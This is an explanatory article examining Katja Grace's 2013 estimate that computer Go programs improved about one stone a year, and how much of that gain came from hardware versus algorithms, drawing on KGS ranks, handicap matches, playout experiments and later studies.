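# Katja Grace's 2013 estimate of progress in computer Go

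## What the report asked and how strength at Go is measured

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more of the board than the other. Programmers have been writing software to play it since the 1960s. In 2013 Katja Grace estimated how quickly Go programs had been getting stronger and how much of the gain came from faster computers. Grace was then a visiting researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, concerned with the risks of advanced AI. The estimate takes up about seven pages of Grace's technical report *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013). MIRI (2013) released the report on 2 August, and the current version is dated 9 December 2013.

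The six domains are Boolean satisfiability (finding true-or-false values that make a logical formula true), game playing (chess and Go), factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research and machine learning. "Algorithmic progress" in the title means better performance from the same amount of computing hardware.

MIRI said in its announcement, *“Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains” Released*, that the report was meant to shed light on the "microeconomics" of an intelligence explosion. An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical process in which AI systems take over the work of improving AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. "Microeconomics" here refers to how much further improvement a given amount of that work would produce. Nobody could observe this process in 2013, so Grace studied how people had improved algorithms in the past.

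Grace suggests that if algorithms reliably take between six months and five years to become twice as good, an intelligence explosion might take about that long too. If gains come in large jumps, a small group that makes one could get ahead of its competitors and stay there. That is less likely if gains come in many small steps. Whether progress accelerates or runs into diminishing returns bears on whether a feedback loop could sustain itself. Grace cautions that raw rates of past progress are "not necessarily strong indicators" of what would follow, because machines smarter than people would probably be more productive researchers and would attract more investment.

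Her summary reports that Go programs "have improved about one stone per year for the last three decades", and that each doubling of hardware adds a diminishing number of Elo points (a measure of strength explained below), "on a scale consistent with accounting for around half of all progress". This is a weaker claim than a measured split, since it means only that the gains from hardware are about the right size to explain half the improvement. She is slightly firmer in her conclusion, where she says the Go and chess figures point to roughly equal contributions from hardware and algorithms.

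Grace calls the paper "a collection of first glances" and says that she will not analyse the data extensively. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace later helped to found, reproduced the summary and added that its points did not account for developments after 2013.

### Ranks, handicap stones and KGS

Amateur Go players hold kyu and dan ranks, which resemble the grades in judo. A beginner starts at about 30 kyu and improves towards 1 kyu. The next rank is 1 dan, and the numbers rise from there. The range of ranks varies by organisation. *Dan and Kyu ranks*, from Japan's Go association, the Nihon Ki-in, lists amateur ranks from 25 kyu to 8 dan, while the Irish Go Association's *Ranking System* runs from 30 kyu to 9 dan. Organisations also set different standards for the same rank, so a 2 kyu in one country may be a 5 kyu in another. Professionals have their own dan ranks, with much smaller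 gaps between them.

Grace's headline figure is measured in stones, a unit that comes from the handicap system. A stronger player can give a weaker one extra moves at the start, and among amateurs one rank of difference corresponds to about one extra stone. In the Irish association's example, a 10 kyu playing an 8 kyu places two black stones on the board before the 8 kyu's first move, and the two should then have roughly equal chances. If programs improve by one stone in a year, this year's program can give last year's a one-stone handicap and still win about half the games. An improvement of thirty stones would take a player from the beginners' ranks to near the top of the amateur scale.

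Stones are an intuitive but slightly imprecise unit. When the players are one rank apart, Black usually gets no extra stone, and White instead gives up most of the komi, the points that compensate White for moving second. The European Go Database, which keeps ratings for European tournaments, therefore counts a handicap of H stones as H − 0.5 ranks. The unit is more doubtful for large handicaps. The usual maximum is nine stones, but some of the early evidence about programs comes from matches with well over nine.

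Much of the later evidence comes from KGS, an online server where people and programs play rated games. According to KGS's *Rating System Math*, the server assumes that when A plays B without a handicap, the probability that A wins is

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^(k(Rank B − Rank A)))

where k sets how much one rank matters. A handicap stone simply lowers White's rank by one for that game. To find a player's rank, the server takes the results that the player actually had, multiplies together the probabilities that the formula gives them, and chooses the rank that makes the product largest. Somebody who has only beaten a 9 kyu and lost to a 1 kyu comes out as a 5 kyu, with a question mark, since the true rank could easily lie anywhere from 8 kyu to 2 kyu. The server repeats this for every player, over and over, and gives each game a weight that depends on its age. It then shifts all the ranks together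 so that they run from around 30 kyu to 9 dan, a step that KGS's *Anchors* describes.

KGS acknowledges that the value of k probably depends on the players' strength, which its rating system accounts for, and that the effect of more than a few handicap stones is probably not linear, which the system does not account for. The system still has a great advantage for measuring programs because their opponents are mostly people, so a program's rank places it on a human scale.

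### Elo ratings and what a stone is worth

Experiments that pit programs against each other usually report Elo ratings instead. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, devised the system for chess, and it turns the difference between two ratings into a prediction. If a player's rating is d points above the opponent's, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

with a win counting as 1 and a draw as one half. Draws are rare or impossible in Go, depending on the komi, so the expected score is in effect the chance of winning. For d = 100 the exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.562. The expected score is therefore 1/1.562, or about 64%. A lead of 200 points gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%, which is odds of ten to one. Only differences carry meaning, and only among players who belong to the same pool. A program that gains 100 points in games against another program has not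 necessarily gained 100 points against people.

The KGS formula and the Elo formula describe the same curve in different units. Setting them equal gives 400k/ln 10, or about 174k, Elo points for each rank. Because k changes with the strength of the players, a rank has no fixed value in Elo points. Labelle (2021), in *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, gives the value on KGS as 148 points for players from 30 to 5 kyu and 226 for players of 2 dan and above. The value rises because stronger players are more consistent and convert a small advantage into a win more often. The formula that the European Go Federation used for many years shows the same pattern.

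| Rating system and level | Chance that the stronger player wins, one rank apart | Elo points per stone |
|---|---|---|
| European, 20 kyu | 62% | 87 |
| European, 1 dan | 73% | 174 |
| European, 7 dan | 81% | 248 |
| KGS, 30 to 5 kyu | 70% | 148 |
| KGS, 2 dan and above | 79% | 226 |
| American Go Association, all levels | about 83% | about 270 |

These values are built into each system and do not exactly match results in real games. Labelle compared the European and American values with European results from 2006 to 2015 and thinks both are unrealistic, because a constant 270 points is clearly too much for weak players and the European curve does not rise steeply enough. Labelle also admits that it is hard to say how reliable the estimates are.

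The exchange rate matters because Grace states the yearly gain in stones, while her evidence about hardware is in Elo points. It also affects the shape of the trend. If a program gains one stone every year as it rises from weak kyu to dan level, its progress is steady in stones but accelerates in Elo points. Grace says more generally that progress that slows down by one measure always speeds up by some other. In her chess example, repeated doublings of a program's speed raise its Elo rating linearly, while the number of positions it examines grows exponentially.

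### Monte Carlo tree search and playouts

For Go programs since about 2006, the natural measure of computing effort is the number of playouts, the simulated games they use to choose moves. Older programs looked ahead through possible replies and scored the resulting positions with hand-written rules. Newer programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which replaces those rules with playouts. The program plays many simulated games from the current position to the end and records who wins each one.

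Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, divides each round of the search into four steps. The program follows the most promising line through the tree of moves that it has examined so far, adds one new position at the end of that line, runs a playout from there, and then updates the record of wins and visits for every position along the line. What counts as promising depends on a formula, most often

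w/v + C × √(ln n / v)

where w is the number of wins recorded for a move, v the number of visits to it, n the number of visits to the position before it, and C a constant that the programmer sets. The first part favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the program has hardly tried. Suppose that C is 1 and that two moves have had one playout each, one ending in a win and the other in a loss. They score 1.83 and 0.83, so the program returns to the winner. As it does so, n grows while v for the neglected move stays at 1, and that move's score creeps up until the program gives it another chance. A typical search runs for 1,000 to 10,000 rounds, after which the program plays the move it has visited most.

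Plaat places GNU Go, a program of the older kind, at around 10 kyu, and says Monte Carlo programs reached 2 or 3 dan within a few years, then stalled at 4 or 5 dan. The rise from 10 kyu to 2 dan is eleven stones, which is a lot for a few years if the usual pace was one stone a year. But the comparison exaggerates the jump if other programs of the older kind were stronger than GNU Go at the time. *Convolutional Monte Carlo Rollouts in Go* (2015) noted that all the strongest programs still used some version of Monte Carlo search at the end of 2015.

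Playouts are useful to Grace because a researcher can set their number exactly. Doubling the playouts per move takes about twice the computation, so a test with 2,000 playouts against 1,000 stands in for a hardware doubling, a twofold increase in the computation a program can use per move. Grace calls the count "a very good proxy for computational intensity". It works best within a single program, because most programs replaced purely random playouts with ones that consult small patterns of stones, and a thousand of those may take more computation than a thousand random ones. The count can't be used for programs that ran no playouts, which include most programs from the first two of the three decades Grace covers.

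### Subtracting the hardware

Grace would have liked to know how much improvement a year of a skilled programmer's time produces. Records of effort are scarce, however. Even when a program has a single author, it is unclear how many hours the author spent on it, or how many of its ideas came from other people. So she works mostly from results. For software, her general method is to take the total progress over a period and subtract the approximate contribution of hardware. If a program gained 300 Elo points while its hardware doubled twice, and each doubling was worth 80 points, then 160 points would belong to hardware and 140 to algorithms. (The numbers here are invented.)

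The method requires knowing what hardware the programs ran on, and Grace often does not have this information. She assumes that hardware improved at the generally known rate and that programmers used the best available. On KGS, owners could run their programs on any machine, and they tended to use more impressive ones for more important competitions. If a program's hardware improved faster than the general rate, the subtraction counts gains from more expensive hardware as algorithmic progress.

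Subtraction is also a problem because it treats the contributions of hardware and algorithms as separate. A faster computer adds more strength to an algorithm that makes good use of extra playouts than to a poor one, and it is not obvious whether to credit that extra strength to the hardware or the algorithm. Running old programs on modern machines would help with both problems, since it holds the hardware fixed. Grace recommends this as future work.

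Grace also warns about the choice of domains. People tend to report on algorithms that are improving fast, sometimes because they want funding for them, and the existence of a benchmark may itself be a sign that people are making progress on a problem. She therefore advises treating many of the estimates as optimistic and trusting competitions over surveys assembled afterwards. Her satisfiability data show how large the difference can be. Solvers in the regular competitions improved by 5–15% a year. João Marques-Silva, who chose problems to illustrate how fast solvers had advanced, reported one that took 1,805 seconds in 1994 and 0.11 seconds in 1996, on hardware that Grace could not identify. Thompson and Sherry (2022), in *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve*, later tried to avoid this selection problem by drawing on 57 textbooks and 1,137 research papers. They list Grace's work on satisfiability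 and factoring among earlier studies of particular algorithms, and complain that claims about the pace of progress have often rested on inadequate data or narrow problems.

Grace adds that easily measured qualities may improve faster than vaguer ones, especially when developers use the measurements to guide their work. This is a minor concern for Go itself, because the programmers were trying to win games and ranks measure how well they did. It is a serious concern when someone uses the rate of progress in Go to estimate progress on tasks that have no ranks, handicaps or agreed way to tell who won.

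## Compiling the ratings and estimating the yearly gain

No single record of program strength covers the three decades, so Grace pieced the trend together from six partial ones. These are a series of prize matches that ended in 2000, the ranks of the program Zen19 on KGS, the ranks of programs that entered KGS tournaments, a list of KGS ranks on the wiki Sensei's Library, retrospective guesses about older programs, and a list of matches between programs and people. She describes the slope in words for only three. She reports no fitted line or margin of error, so she appears to have estimated "about one stone per year" by eye from the charts.

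Several of Grace's charts put kyu and dan ranks on one axis by counting 1 dan as 1, 1 kyu as 0, 2 kyu as −1, and so on. Each unit is one stone, so a program that climbs from 5 kyu to 3 dan goes from −4 to 3, a gain of seven stones. Her charts of the KGS tournaments from 2005 to 2008 keep the kyu numbers, so improvement appears as a falling line.

### Prize matches up to 2000

From 1985 to 2000 the Ing Foundation in Taiwan sponsored a yearly tournament for Go programs. The winner then played inseis, trainee professionals who were typically in their early teens and about as strong as a European 6 dan. The foundation offered one prize at each of a series of decreasing handicaps, starting at 17 stones, and a program normally had to win two games out of three. Nick Wedd's list of human–computer matches at computer-go.info gives the results. Goliath won at 17 stones in 1991 and lost at 15. Programs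 failed at 15 again in 1993 and 1994. HandTalk won at 15 and then at 13 in 1995, lost at 11 in 1996, and won at 11 in 1997. A different program tried 9 stones each year from 1998 to 2000, and each lost all three games.

Grace estimates progress at a bit under a stone a year and calls it jumpy, because the record went from 17 stones to 13 in one year and did not change in three others. She notes that the record could only move in steps of two stones. This makes the jumps look bigger than they were. The drop from 17 stones in 1991 to 13 in 1995 averages one stone a year, and HandTalk had come within one game of the 15-stone prize in 1993. Luck also plays a large part in a three-game match. A program with a 35% chance of winning each game wins the match 28% of the time.

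The two-stone steps also make the yearly gain less precise. Taken at face value, the results mean that the best program needed between 15 and 17 stones in 1991 and between 9 and 11 in 2000. That is a gain of four to eight stones over nine years, or 0.4 to 0.9 a year, and Grace's figure is at the top of that range. The opponents changed too. Wedd lists a 16-year-old 6 dan in 1989, three young 5 dans in 1991 and three 12-year-old 3 dans in 1993, though these ranks may come from different scales.

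A bigger problem is that the inseis hardly knew the programs they were playing. Wedd warns that someone who plays the same program repeatedly can improve against it by nine stones or more. In July 1998 Jean-loup Gailly, a 5 kyu amateur who had spent many games looking for HandTalk's weaknesses, gave it at least 17 stones and won. That result would make HandTalk about 22 kyu, while its win against the inseis eight months earlier would make it about 6 kyu. Gailly had the commercial version, which may have been weaker, but Wedd thinks the practice mattered more. Müller's *Computer Go Game Records* includes another result that is hard to reconcile with the prize matches. In 1997 Janice Kim, a 1 dan professional, gave HandTalk 25 stones at an AI conference and won by a few points, which suggests HandTalk was about 20 kyu.

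The gap between these estimates is about half of the thirty stones that programs supposedly gained in thirty years. It affects the slope of the Ing results less than their level, since each year's inseis may have been equally unprepared. But it makes it hard to tell where the series should join the KGS ranks.

### Ranks on KGS

KGS ranks are better evidence because a program can play hundreds of rated games on KGS against people of many strengths. Grace averaged the ranks that Zen19, a version of the leading program Zen, held each month when it played tournament games. She added some readings from archived copies of its rank graph. Zen19 gained close to one dan a year from 2009 to 2013.

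Some of these steps can be dated from posts on the forum Life in 19x19, where yoyoma, a pseudonymous member who helped keep the Sensei's Library list up to date, announced each new rank. Yoyoma (2010), in *Zen19 had made 3d on kgs!*, reported that Zen19 was the first program to hold 3 dan for at least 20 games, in August 2010, and had also been the first to hold 1 and 2 dan. Yoyoma (2012), in *Computers reach 6d on KGS*, reported that a second account, Zen19D, was holding 5 dan by June 2011 and reached 6 dan in March 2012. Zen had therefore gained three ranks in 19 months, nearly twice Grace's rate. In a poll attached to the 2012 post, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan within two years. Zen did so on a third account in January 2016, after almost four years, which brings the average since August 2010 to about 0.7 ranks a year. Four or five years is evidently a short period for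 estimating a rate.

The accounts also differed in how fast they played. In August 2010 Zen19 played fast games, while Zen19N ran the same program with half an hour on the clock plus extra time, and was on the border between 1 kyu and 1 dan. Some forum members thought that people play worse when hurried, and one did "not buy 3 dan for a second". By March 2012 Zen19N was 5 dan, even though it ran on slower hardware than Zen19D. The slow account had gained four or five ranks while the fast ones gained three, so the choice of account affects the estimated yearly gain as well as the rating.

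Grace's tournament charts follow many programs from 2005 to 2013. KGS recorded each program's rank when it entered a tournament, and that rank reflected all its rated games on the server. Many entrants had no rank, presumably because they had not played enough rated games. Faster hardware may also explain part of a program's rise, since owners chose their own machines.

For 2009 to 2013, Grace kept only the programs that reached dan rank at some point, and dropped one data point as improbable without saying which. The dan requirement makes sense for following the best programs, and by 2013 it can hardly have excluded any of them. But it removes programs that stayed at kyu level, so the ratings of the remaining programs will tend to rise faster than those of all the entrants. It could even steepen the trend of the best programs slightly, if one that was near the top in 2009 never reached 1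 dan.

Tracking only the top-ranked program can overstate strength, because every rank has some error and the highest of many ranks is more likely than the others to be too high. The Sensei's Library list guards against this by counting a rank only when a program has held it for 20 rated games in a row. In 2011, for example, Crazy Stone reached 5 dan but fell back to 4 dan after a few days, while Zen19D seemed to be keeping its rank, as yoyoma noted in *Computers reach 5d on KGS*. Grace estimates a gain of about one stone a year from the list, which covers roughly 2007 to 2012, and calls it a "reasonable sanity check" on her method.

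The agreement among Zen19's record, the tournament charts and the Sensei's Library list is a useful check on how Grace extracted the ranks. It doesn't rule out an error in the ranks themselves, because all three sources come from KGS. If fast games made programs look stronger than they were, they did so in all three. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the sources were independent.

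The Computer Go Server, on which programs played only each other, provides ratings independent of KGS. Yamashita (2020), in *CGOS max rating graph*, charted the server's highest ratings and described progress from 2006 to 2012 as slow. This need not contradict the gains on KGS, because Yamashita was writing after a much larger jump in 2016, and Elo points gained against other programs do not convert directly into stones against people.

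### Wedd's matches as a check

Grace mentions Wedd's list last and takes no slope from it, because the results have to be adjusted for handicaps, many of them large. Wedd later made those adjustments and drew the graph in computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*. It includes public games on the full-size board between a leading program and a person of known rank, with a handicap below 18 stones. When the person lost, the graph shows a dark band below a certain strength, because the program was probably not that weak, and when the person won, it shows a light band above that strength. The program's likely strength is where the dark and light bands meet.

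To place every game on one scale, Wedd assumes that a stone is worth the same at all levels and that a handicap of n stones is worth n − ½ stones. A 1 dan professional counts as 6⅓ on the amateur dan scale, and each further professional rank adds a third of a stone, up to 9 for a 9 dan professional. Zen beat Masaki Takemiya, a 9 dan professional, with a four-stone handicap in March 2012, which puts its strength at 9 − 3.5 = 5.5, between 5 and 6 dan. Zen reached 6 dan on KGS in the same month. This close match is the best outside support for the KGS ranks, although the British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* cautions that it is unclear how seriously professionals took these exhibition games.

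Applying Wedd's assumptions to some of the best wins on the list gives a rough trend. The inseis count as 6 dan here. The table leaves out AlphaGo, which beat a professional without a handicap in October 2015.

| Date | Program and handicap | Opponent | Implied strength | Stones gained per year since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 1991 | Goliath, 17 stones | Inseis | 11–12 kyu | – |
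| November 1997 | HandTalk, 11 stones | Inseis | 5–6 kyu | 1.0 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone, 7 stones | 4 dan professional | 1 dan | 0.5 |
| March 2012 | Zen, 4 stones | 9 dan professional | 5–6 dan | 1.4 |
| March 2016 | Zen, 3 stones | 9 dan professional | 6–7 dan | 0.25 |

The average from 1991 to 2012 is 0.8 stones a year, close to Grace's figure. But the pace varied widely, which bears on her conclusion that Go made "fairly consistent amounts of progress" over periods of a few years. The list has no full-size-board win from 1998 to 2007 that implies more strength than HandTalk's in 1997. The British Go Association likewise says that progress had slowed by 2006, before Monte Carlo tree search arrived. Gelly, Schoenauer and colleagues write in *The Grand Challenge of Computer Go* (2012) that ranks have "jumped" since then, from weak kyu to strong amateur dan.

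Progress in the slow decade may have been faster than it appears, however. If the inseis' inexperience made HandTalk look stronger than it was, and it was really about 10 kyu in 1997, programs gained about 0.9 stones a year from then until the end of 2008. Wedd considers Monte Carlo programs harder to exploit because the randomness in their play makes it difficult to set up a known blunder. The later matches should therefore overstate programs' strength less than the early ones did, so comparing the two would understate the gain.

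Wedd lists several weaknesses in the data. The human players' ranks come from national and online systems that differ considerably, but the graph treats nearly all of them alike. The "leading" program in a match may have been a grade or so weaker than the strongest of its day. The programs also ran on very different hardware. In August 2008 MoGo used 3,200 processor cores to beat an 8 dan professional with a nine-stone handicap, while a month later Crazy Stone beat a 4 dan professional with an eight-stone handicap on a machine with eight cores. Under Wedd's assumptions the two results imply almost the same strength. Because hardware varied so much, neither the graph nor Grace's charts show progress in software alone.

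### How much of the three decades rests on recollection

For the 1980s, Grace relies on what people in computer Go believed about the strength of older programs. Her chart combines estimates from Sensei's Library with those of David Fotland, who wrote the program The Many Faces of Go. Fotland warned that data from before programs played on KGS are poor, because programs seldom entered human tournaments and so never received ratings. Grace cites a page by Fotland from February 2002, so his own estimates fall within the period his warning covers. AI Impacts later reused the chart in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* and repeated the warning in a note.

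Poor early data have little effect on a thirty-year average. To gain thirty stones and reach 6 dan in 2012, programs would have had to start at 25 kyu in 1982. The British Go Association describes a program from 1973 as about 20 to 25 kyu, and says that another, described in a 1978 report, beat a 22 kyu player. If the best program of 1982 was 22 kyu, the gain is 27 stones, or 0.9 a year. If that guess is wrong by five stones in either direction, the average still falls between 0.7 and 1.1. A beginner is about 30 kyu, which leaves little room for a larger error on the weak side.

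The course of progress between the two ends is much less certain. The ranks from 2009 to 2013 are the best supported, since they come from many games against people and some outside matches agree with them. Those from 2005 to 2008 have the same basis but fewer checks. The evidence for 1989 to 2000 is the Ing matches, a handful of games at handicaps so large that the result depended heavily on how well the opponent knew the program. The estimates for most of the 1980s and for 2001 to 2004, about a third of the three decades, rest almost entirely on recollection. Recollection also has to connect the Ing matches to the KGS ranks, since the two series never overlap and measure strength in different ways.

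## Dividing the gain between hardware and algorithms

To subtract hardware's contribution from the gain of about a stone a year, Grace needed to know how much stronger a program becomes when only its computing power increases. She found two experiments that measured this, both with Monte Carlo programs.

### Two experiments on computing power

The first experiment, reported in *PACHI* (Baudiš and Gailly, 2012), matched the open-source program Pachi against another program, Fuego, on the full-size board. Fuego always had 550,000 playouts per move. Pachi started with 15,625, and Baudiš and Gailly doubled that number nine times, up to 8 million, with 5,000 games per test. In the middle of the range, where the two programs used about equal resources, each doubling raised Pachi's rating by about 100 Elo points. The gain fell to about 50 points at the top of the range, though they saw no sign of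 a plateau. They stopped at 8 million playouts because each game already took more than nine hours.

Don Dailey ran the second experiment in 2008 with MoGo, then one of the best programs, and FatMan, a much weaker one. MoGo began with 64 playouts per move and FatMan with 1,024, which made them about equally strong. Each further level doubled both numbers, and the gains again shrank as the numbers rose. At the starting level, MoGo roughly matched FatMan with a sixteenth of the playouts, so its better algorithm was worth about four hardware doublings, or somewhat less if its playouts were slower.

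Grace summarises both results as diminishing gains "in the region of 100 per doubling". She also says that a sixfold speedup, or about 2.6 doublings, gives around 260 points in the middle of the range, which is the same rate.

### From 100 points a doubling to "around half"

Grace doesn't show how she got from these results to "around half of all progress", so the following calculation is a reconstruction. If computers double in speed every 18 to 24 months, the usual range for Moore's law, and each doubling adds 100 Elo points, then hardware adds 50 to 67 points a year. If a stone is worth 100 points, hardware supplies 50–67% of the one-stone annual gain, and algorithms must supply the other 33 to 50 points. Those points equal a third to a half of a doubling, so better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given strength every 24 to 36 months.

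This matches Grace's wording well, but 100 Elo points is a low value for a stone. European ratings count 100 points per rank, according to the Irish Go Association, but these are not Elo points. Under the European Go Database's formula, a rank is worth 100 Elo points only at about 15 kyu.

Silver and colleagues at DeepMind (2016) give a much higher value in their *Nature* paper on the program AlphaGo. In the caption to their chart of program ratings, they equate a gap of 230 points with a 79% chance of winning and with roughly one amateur dan rank on KGS. At 230 points per stone, hardware explains less than a third of the yearly gain.

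| Elo points per stone | Source of the value | Hardware's share of one stone a year | Time for algorithms to halve the computation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | Pachi against Fuego | 71–95% | 5–30 years |
| 100 | European points treated as Elo | 50–67% | 24–36 months |
| 148 | KGS, 30 to 5 kyu | 34–45% | 12–15 months |
| 230 | AlphaGo paper | 22–29% | about 7 months |

The 230-point figure is not independent of KGS's value of 226 for players of 2 dan and above, because the chart's caption cites the KGS formula. The chart also appears inconsistent with its caption. In *Elo Win Probability Calculator*, Labelle reads about 160 points per rank off the chart's axis and derives 153 to 187 from AlphaGo's handicap games.

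A dan-level value is wrong for most of the three decades, when programs still played at kyu level. Over the climb from 25 kyu to 6 dan, the KGS values average about 166 points per stone, using the midpoint for ranks between 5 kyu and 2 dan. At that average, hardware accounts for 30–40% of the gain, and better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given strength every 10 to 12 months. By this estimate, Grace's figure of "around half" for hardware is somewhat too high.

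Baudiš and Gailly varied the handicap in games against Fuego and found that an extra stone was worth only about 70 points. There is a good case for using this figure, since it comes from the same pair of programs as the 100 points per doubling. It makes a doubling worth 1.4 stones in the middle of their range, which puts hardware's share of the gain at 71–95%. At the top of the range, where a doubling adds only 50 points, the share drops to 36–48%. Hardware's share therefore depends on both how many points a stone is worth and where a program is on the curve.

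### Small boards, program opponents and people

Dailey's games were played on a 9 by 9 board, which has less than a quarter of the points of a full board. Grace mentions this only in her list of references, as part of the source's title. Bourki, Chaslot and colleagues (2010), in *Scalability and Parallelization of Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, tested how much board size matters by playing MoGo against a copy of itself with half as many playouts. The Elo figures below are converted from their winning rates.

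| Playouts per move, weaker side | Wins for twice the playouts, 9×9 | Elo gain | Wins for twice the playouts, 19×19 | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.1% | 156 | 90.5% | 392 |
| 4,000 | 68.7% | 137 | 84.5% | 295 |
| 16,000 | 66.5% | 119 | 80.2% | 243 |
| 256,000 | 61.0% | 78 | 58.5% | 60 |

At low numbers of playouts, doubling the number adds more than twice as much playing strength on the full board as on the small one. By 256,000 playouts, the difference has disappeared. Small-board results therefore understate how much better hardware helped programs on modest machines, but they are a fair guide for programs with a lot of computing power.

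These gains are all inflated, however, because MoGo was playing itself. When Baudiš and Gailly gave Pachi two processor cores instead of one, it gained 380 points against its one-core version but only 150 against Fuego. They call the usual practice of reporting only self-play "rather misleading". Their result also shows that an illustration in Grace's report is too low. She gives a program roughly a 65% chance of beating the same program with half the computing power, which is what a 100-point lead implies, but the 100 points for Pachi came from games against Fuego. Pachi's 380-point gain against itself implies a winning rate of about 90%.

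A further problem is that the yearly gain of one stone comes mostly from games against people. Bourki and colleagues say it is widely known that extra computing power helps much less against people, or against programs of a different type, than in self-play. They also found positions where it doesn't help at all. Many involve capturing races, in which each player tries to capture the other's group first. In one race that was already won, the right move was to play elsewhere. MoGo did so every time with 1,000 playouts but only 58% of the time with 30,000. Bourki and colleagues say that even a beginner can solve such positions. Commenting on Dailey's study in the forum thread *Go questions*, Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone, guessed that returns diminish even faster against people.

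Pachi's ranks on KGS allow a rough check. It held 1 dan on a desktop computer running eight threads (parallel streams of computation) and 3 dan on a cluster of 64 machines with 22 threads each. Baudiš and Gailly put the cluster about three stones above one of its machines, which by their other measurements should have been one or two stones stronger than the desktop. The cluster should therefore have been four or five stones stronger than the desktop, but against people it ranked only two higher. Since KGS ranks are whole numbers, the true gap could be anywhere from one to three ranks. This is only one program, but it suggests that experiments between programs overstate hardware's contribution to KGS ranks, perhaps by a factor of two.

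### Before 2006, and the problem of separating the two

Monte Carlo programs cover only about the last seven of Grace's thirty years. Nobody measured what a hardware doubling was worth in the earlier years, and there is reason to think it was worth less. Wedd writes on computer-go.info that extra processing power had little effect on Go programs from about 2000 to 2006. Chess programs could use it to look further ahead, but Go programs could not use it effectively until Monte Carlo tree search arrived. If hardware added nothing in those six years and 100 points per doubling in the other 24, its average contribution over the three decades falls by a fifth.

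Monte Carlo search also used the computing power that had built up in the meantime. The division of credit between hardware and algorithms can depend on which is upgraded first, as an example with invented numbers shows. Computers become eight times faster between 2000 and 2006, but an old program plays no better on the faster machines. A new program is 100 points stronger than the old one on the 2000 machine and 400 points stronger on the 2006 machine. If the hardware is upgraded first, the algorithm gets credit for all 400 points, whereas if the program is upgraded first, the algorithm gets 100 points and the hardware gets 300. Both calculations are correct, so hardware's share can be either zero or 75%.

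Pachi shows the same kind of interaction on a smaller scale. One of its rules makes the search favour moves close to the opponent's last move. In games against Fuego, removing this rule weakened Pachi by 66 Elo points at 20,000 playouts per move and by 121 points at 250,000, so the rule was worth nearly twice as much with more computing power. Other improvements lose value as computing power grows, which rules out a simple correction.

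AlphaGo is a more extreme case. Its neural networks suggest moves and judge positions, and Silver and colleagues say that evaluating these networks takes several orders of magnitude more computation than traditional methods. Programmers could hardly have used such networks in the 1990s, even if they had known how to train them.

### An estimate from matches against people

Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) used match results instead of experiments in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*. They collected games between programs and people, with Wedd's list as a key source, and asked developers and players for missing details. They inferred each program's rank much as Wedd did, then converted it to points using the European federation's scale. Because they found very little hardware data for early programs, they limited the analysis of computing power to the years since 1990.

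They then fitted a straight line to strength against the logarithm of computing power, using 104 observations. Each tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 246 more points, or about 74 per doubling. This is roughly similar to the Pachi result, although the two scales differ. Variation in computing power explained 49% of the variation in strength.

That 49% looks like a striking confirmation of Grace's "around half", but it measures something else. It describes how closely the strength of individual programs follows their computing power, which is different from the share of the yearly gain that hardware produced. A figure closer to Grace's can be worked out from their other results. The computing power that programs used grew by 95% a year, which at 246 points per tenfold increase comes to about 71 points a year. Programs gained 84 points a year on average, so computing power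 would account for about 85% of the gain. (The 84 points cover the period since the 1970s, so the match is loose.)

This estimate is almost certainly too high. The fitted line has no separate term for the passage of time, so any algorithmic improvement that arrived alongside faster machines counts as an effect of the machines. Thompson and colleagues tried to correct for this by relating changes in strength to changes in computing power, which lowered the estimate to 209 points per tenfold increase. But that method cannot separate the two effects when a new algorithm and a much bigger machine arrive together, as they did with AlphaGo. They acknowledge in their conclusion that the effect of computing power implicitly includes the algorithm changes needed to use it.

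Thompson and colleagues' growth rate for computing power may be more useful than their percentages. They found that computing power doubled about once a year, faster than the 18 to 24 months in the reconstruction above, because developers bought or borrowed bigger machines as well as newer ones. If the programs in Grace's data followed the same path, hardware added about 96 Elo points a year at her rate of 100 per doubling. That would be 42% of a stone if a stone is worth 230 points, or 58% if it is worth 166, so hardware and algorithms would again each account for around half of the gain. However, the data run past 2013 and include AlphaGo's enormous machines, so computing power probably grew more slowly in Grace's period.

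### Running old programs on new machines

Grace recommended running old programs on modern machines. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* describes an attempt at a similar experiment in chess. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whom Grace thanks in her report, had asked for it.

The first obstacle was finding an old program that still worked with current testing software. Rebel 6.0, from a series that was among the strongest of the 1980s and 1990s, could be made to run, but it lost all 1,000 games against a recent version of Stockfish, a leading chess program. This showed that Rebel was much weaker, but not by how much. Based on the gap in their published ratings, the experimenter would have expected about one draw in 2,199 games.

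The experimenter therefore chose a shorter span and compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over that period, good desktop processors became about eight times faster. Stockfish 3 gained 189 Elo points when given eight times the computing power, and needed about 32 times its original computing power to match Stockfish 13. The 189 points are about half of the 379-point gap between the versions on a public rating list, and about 30% of the 631-point gap in Stockfish's own tests, so the post concludes that hardware explains 30–50% of progress.

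That conclusion seems to contain a mistake. The gaps apparently come from tests on equivalent hardware, so they would already measure algorithmic progress alone, and the gain from hardware would be added to them. Hardware's share is then 189 out of 568 or 820 points, which is 33% or 23%. Counting in doublings gives a similar answer of 38%, because hardware contributed three doublings and algorithms the equivalent of five. The games were very fast, at 30 seconds or less, and the result may differ in slower games.

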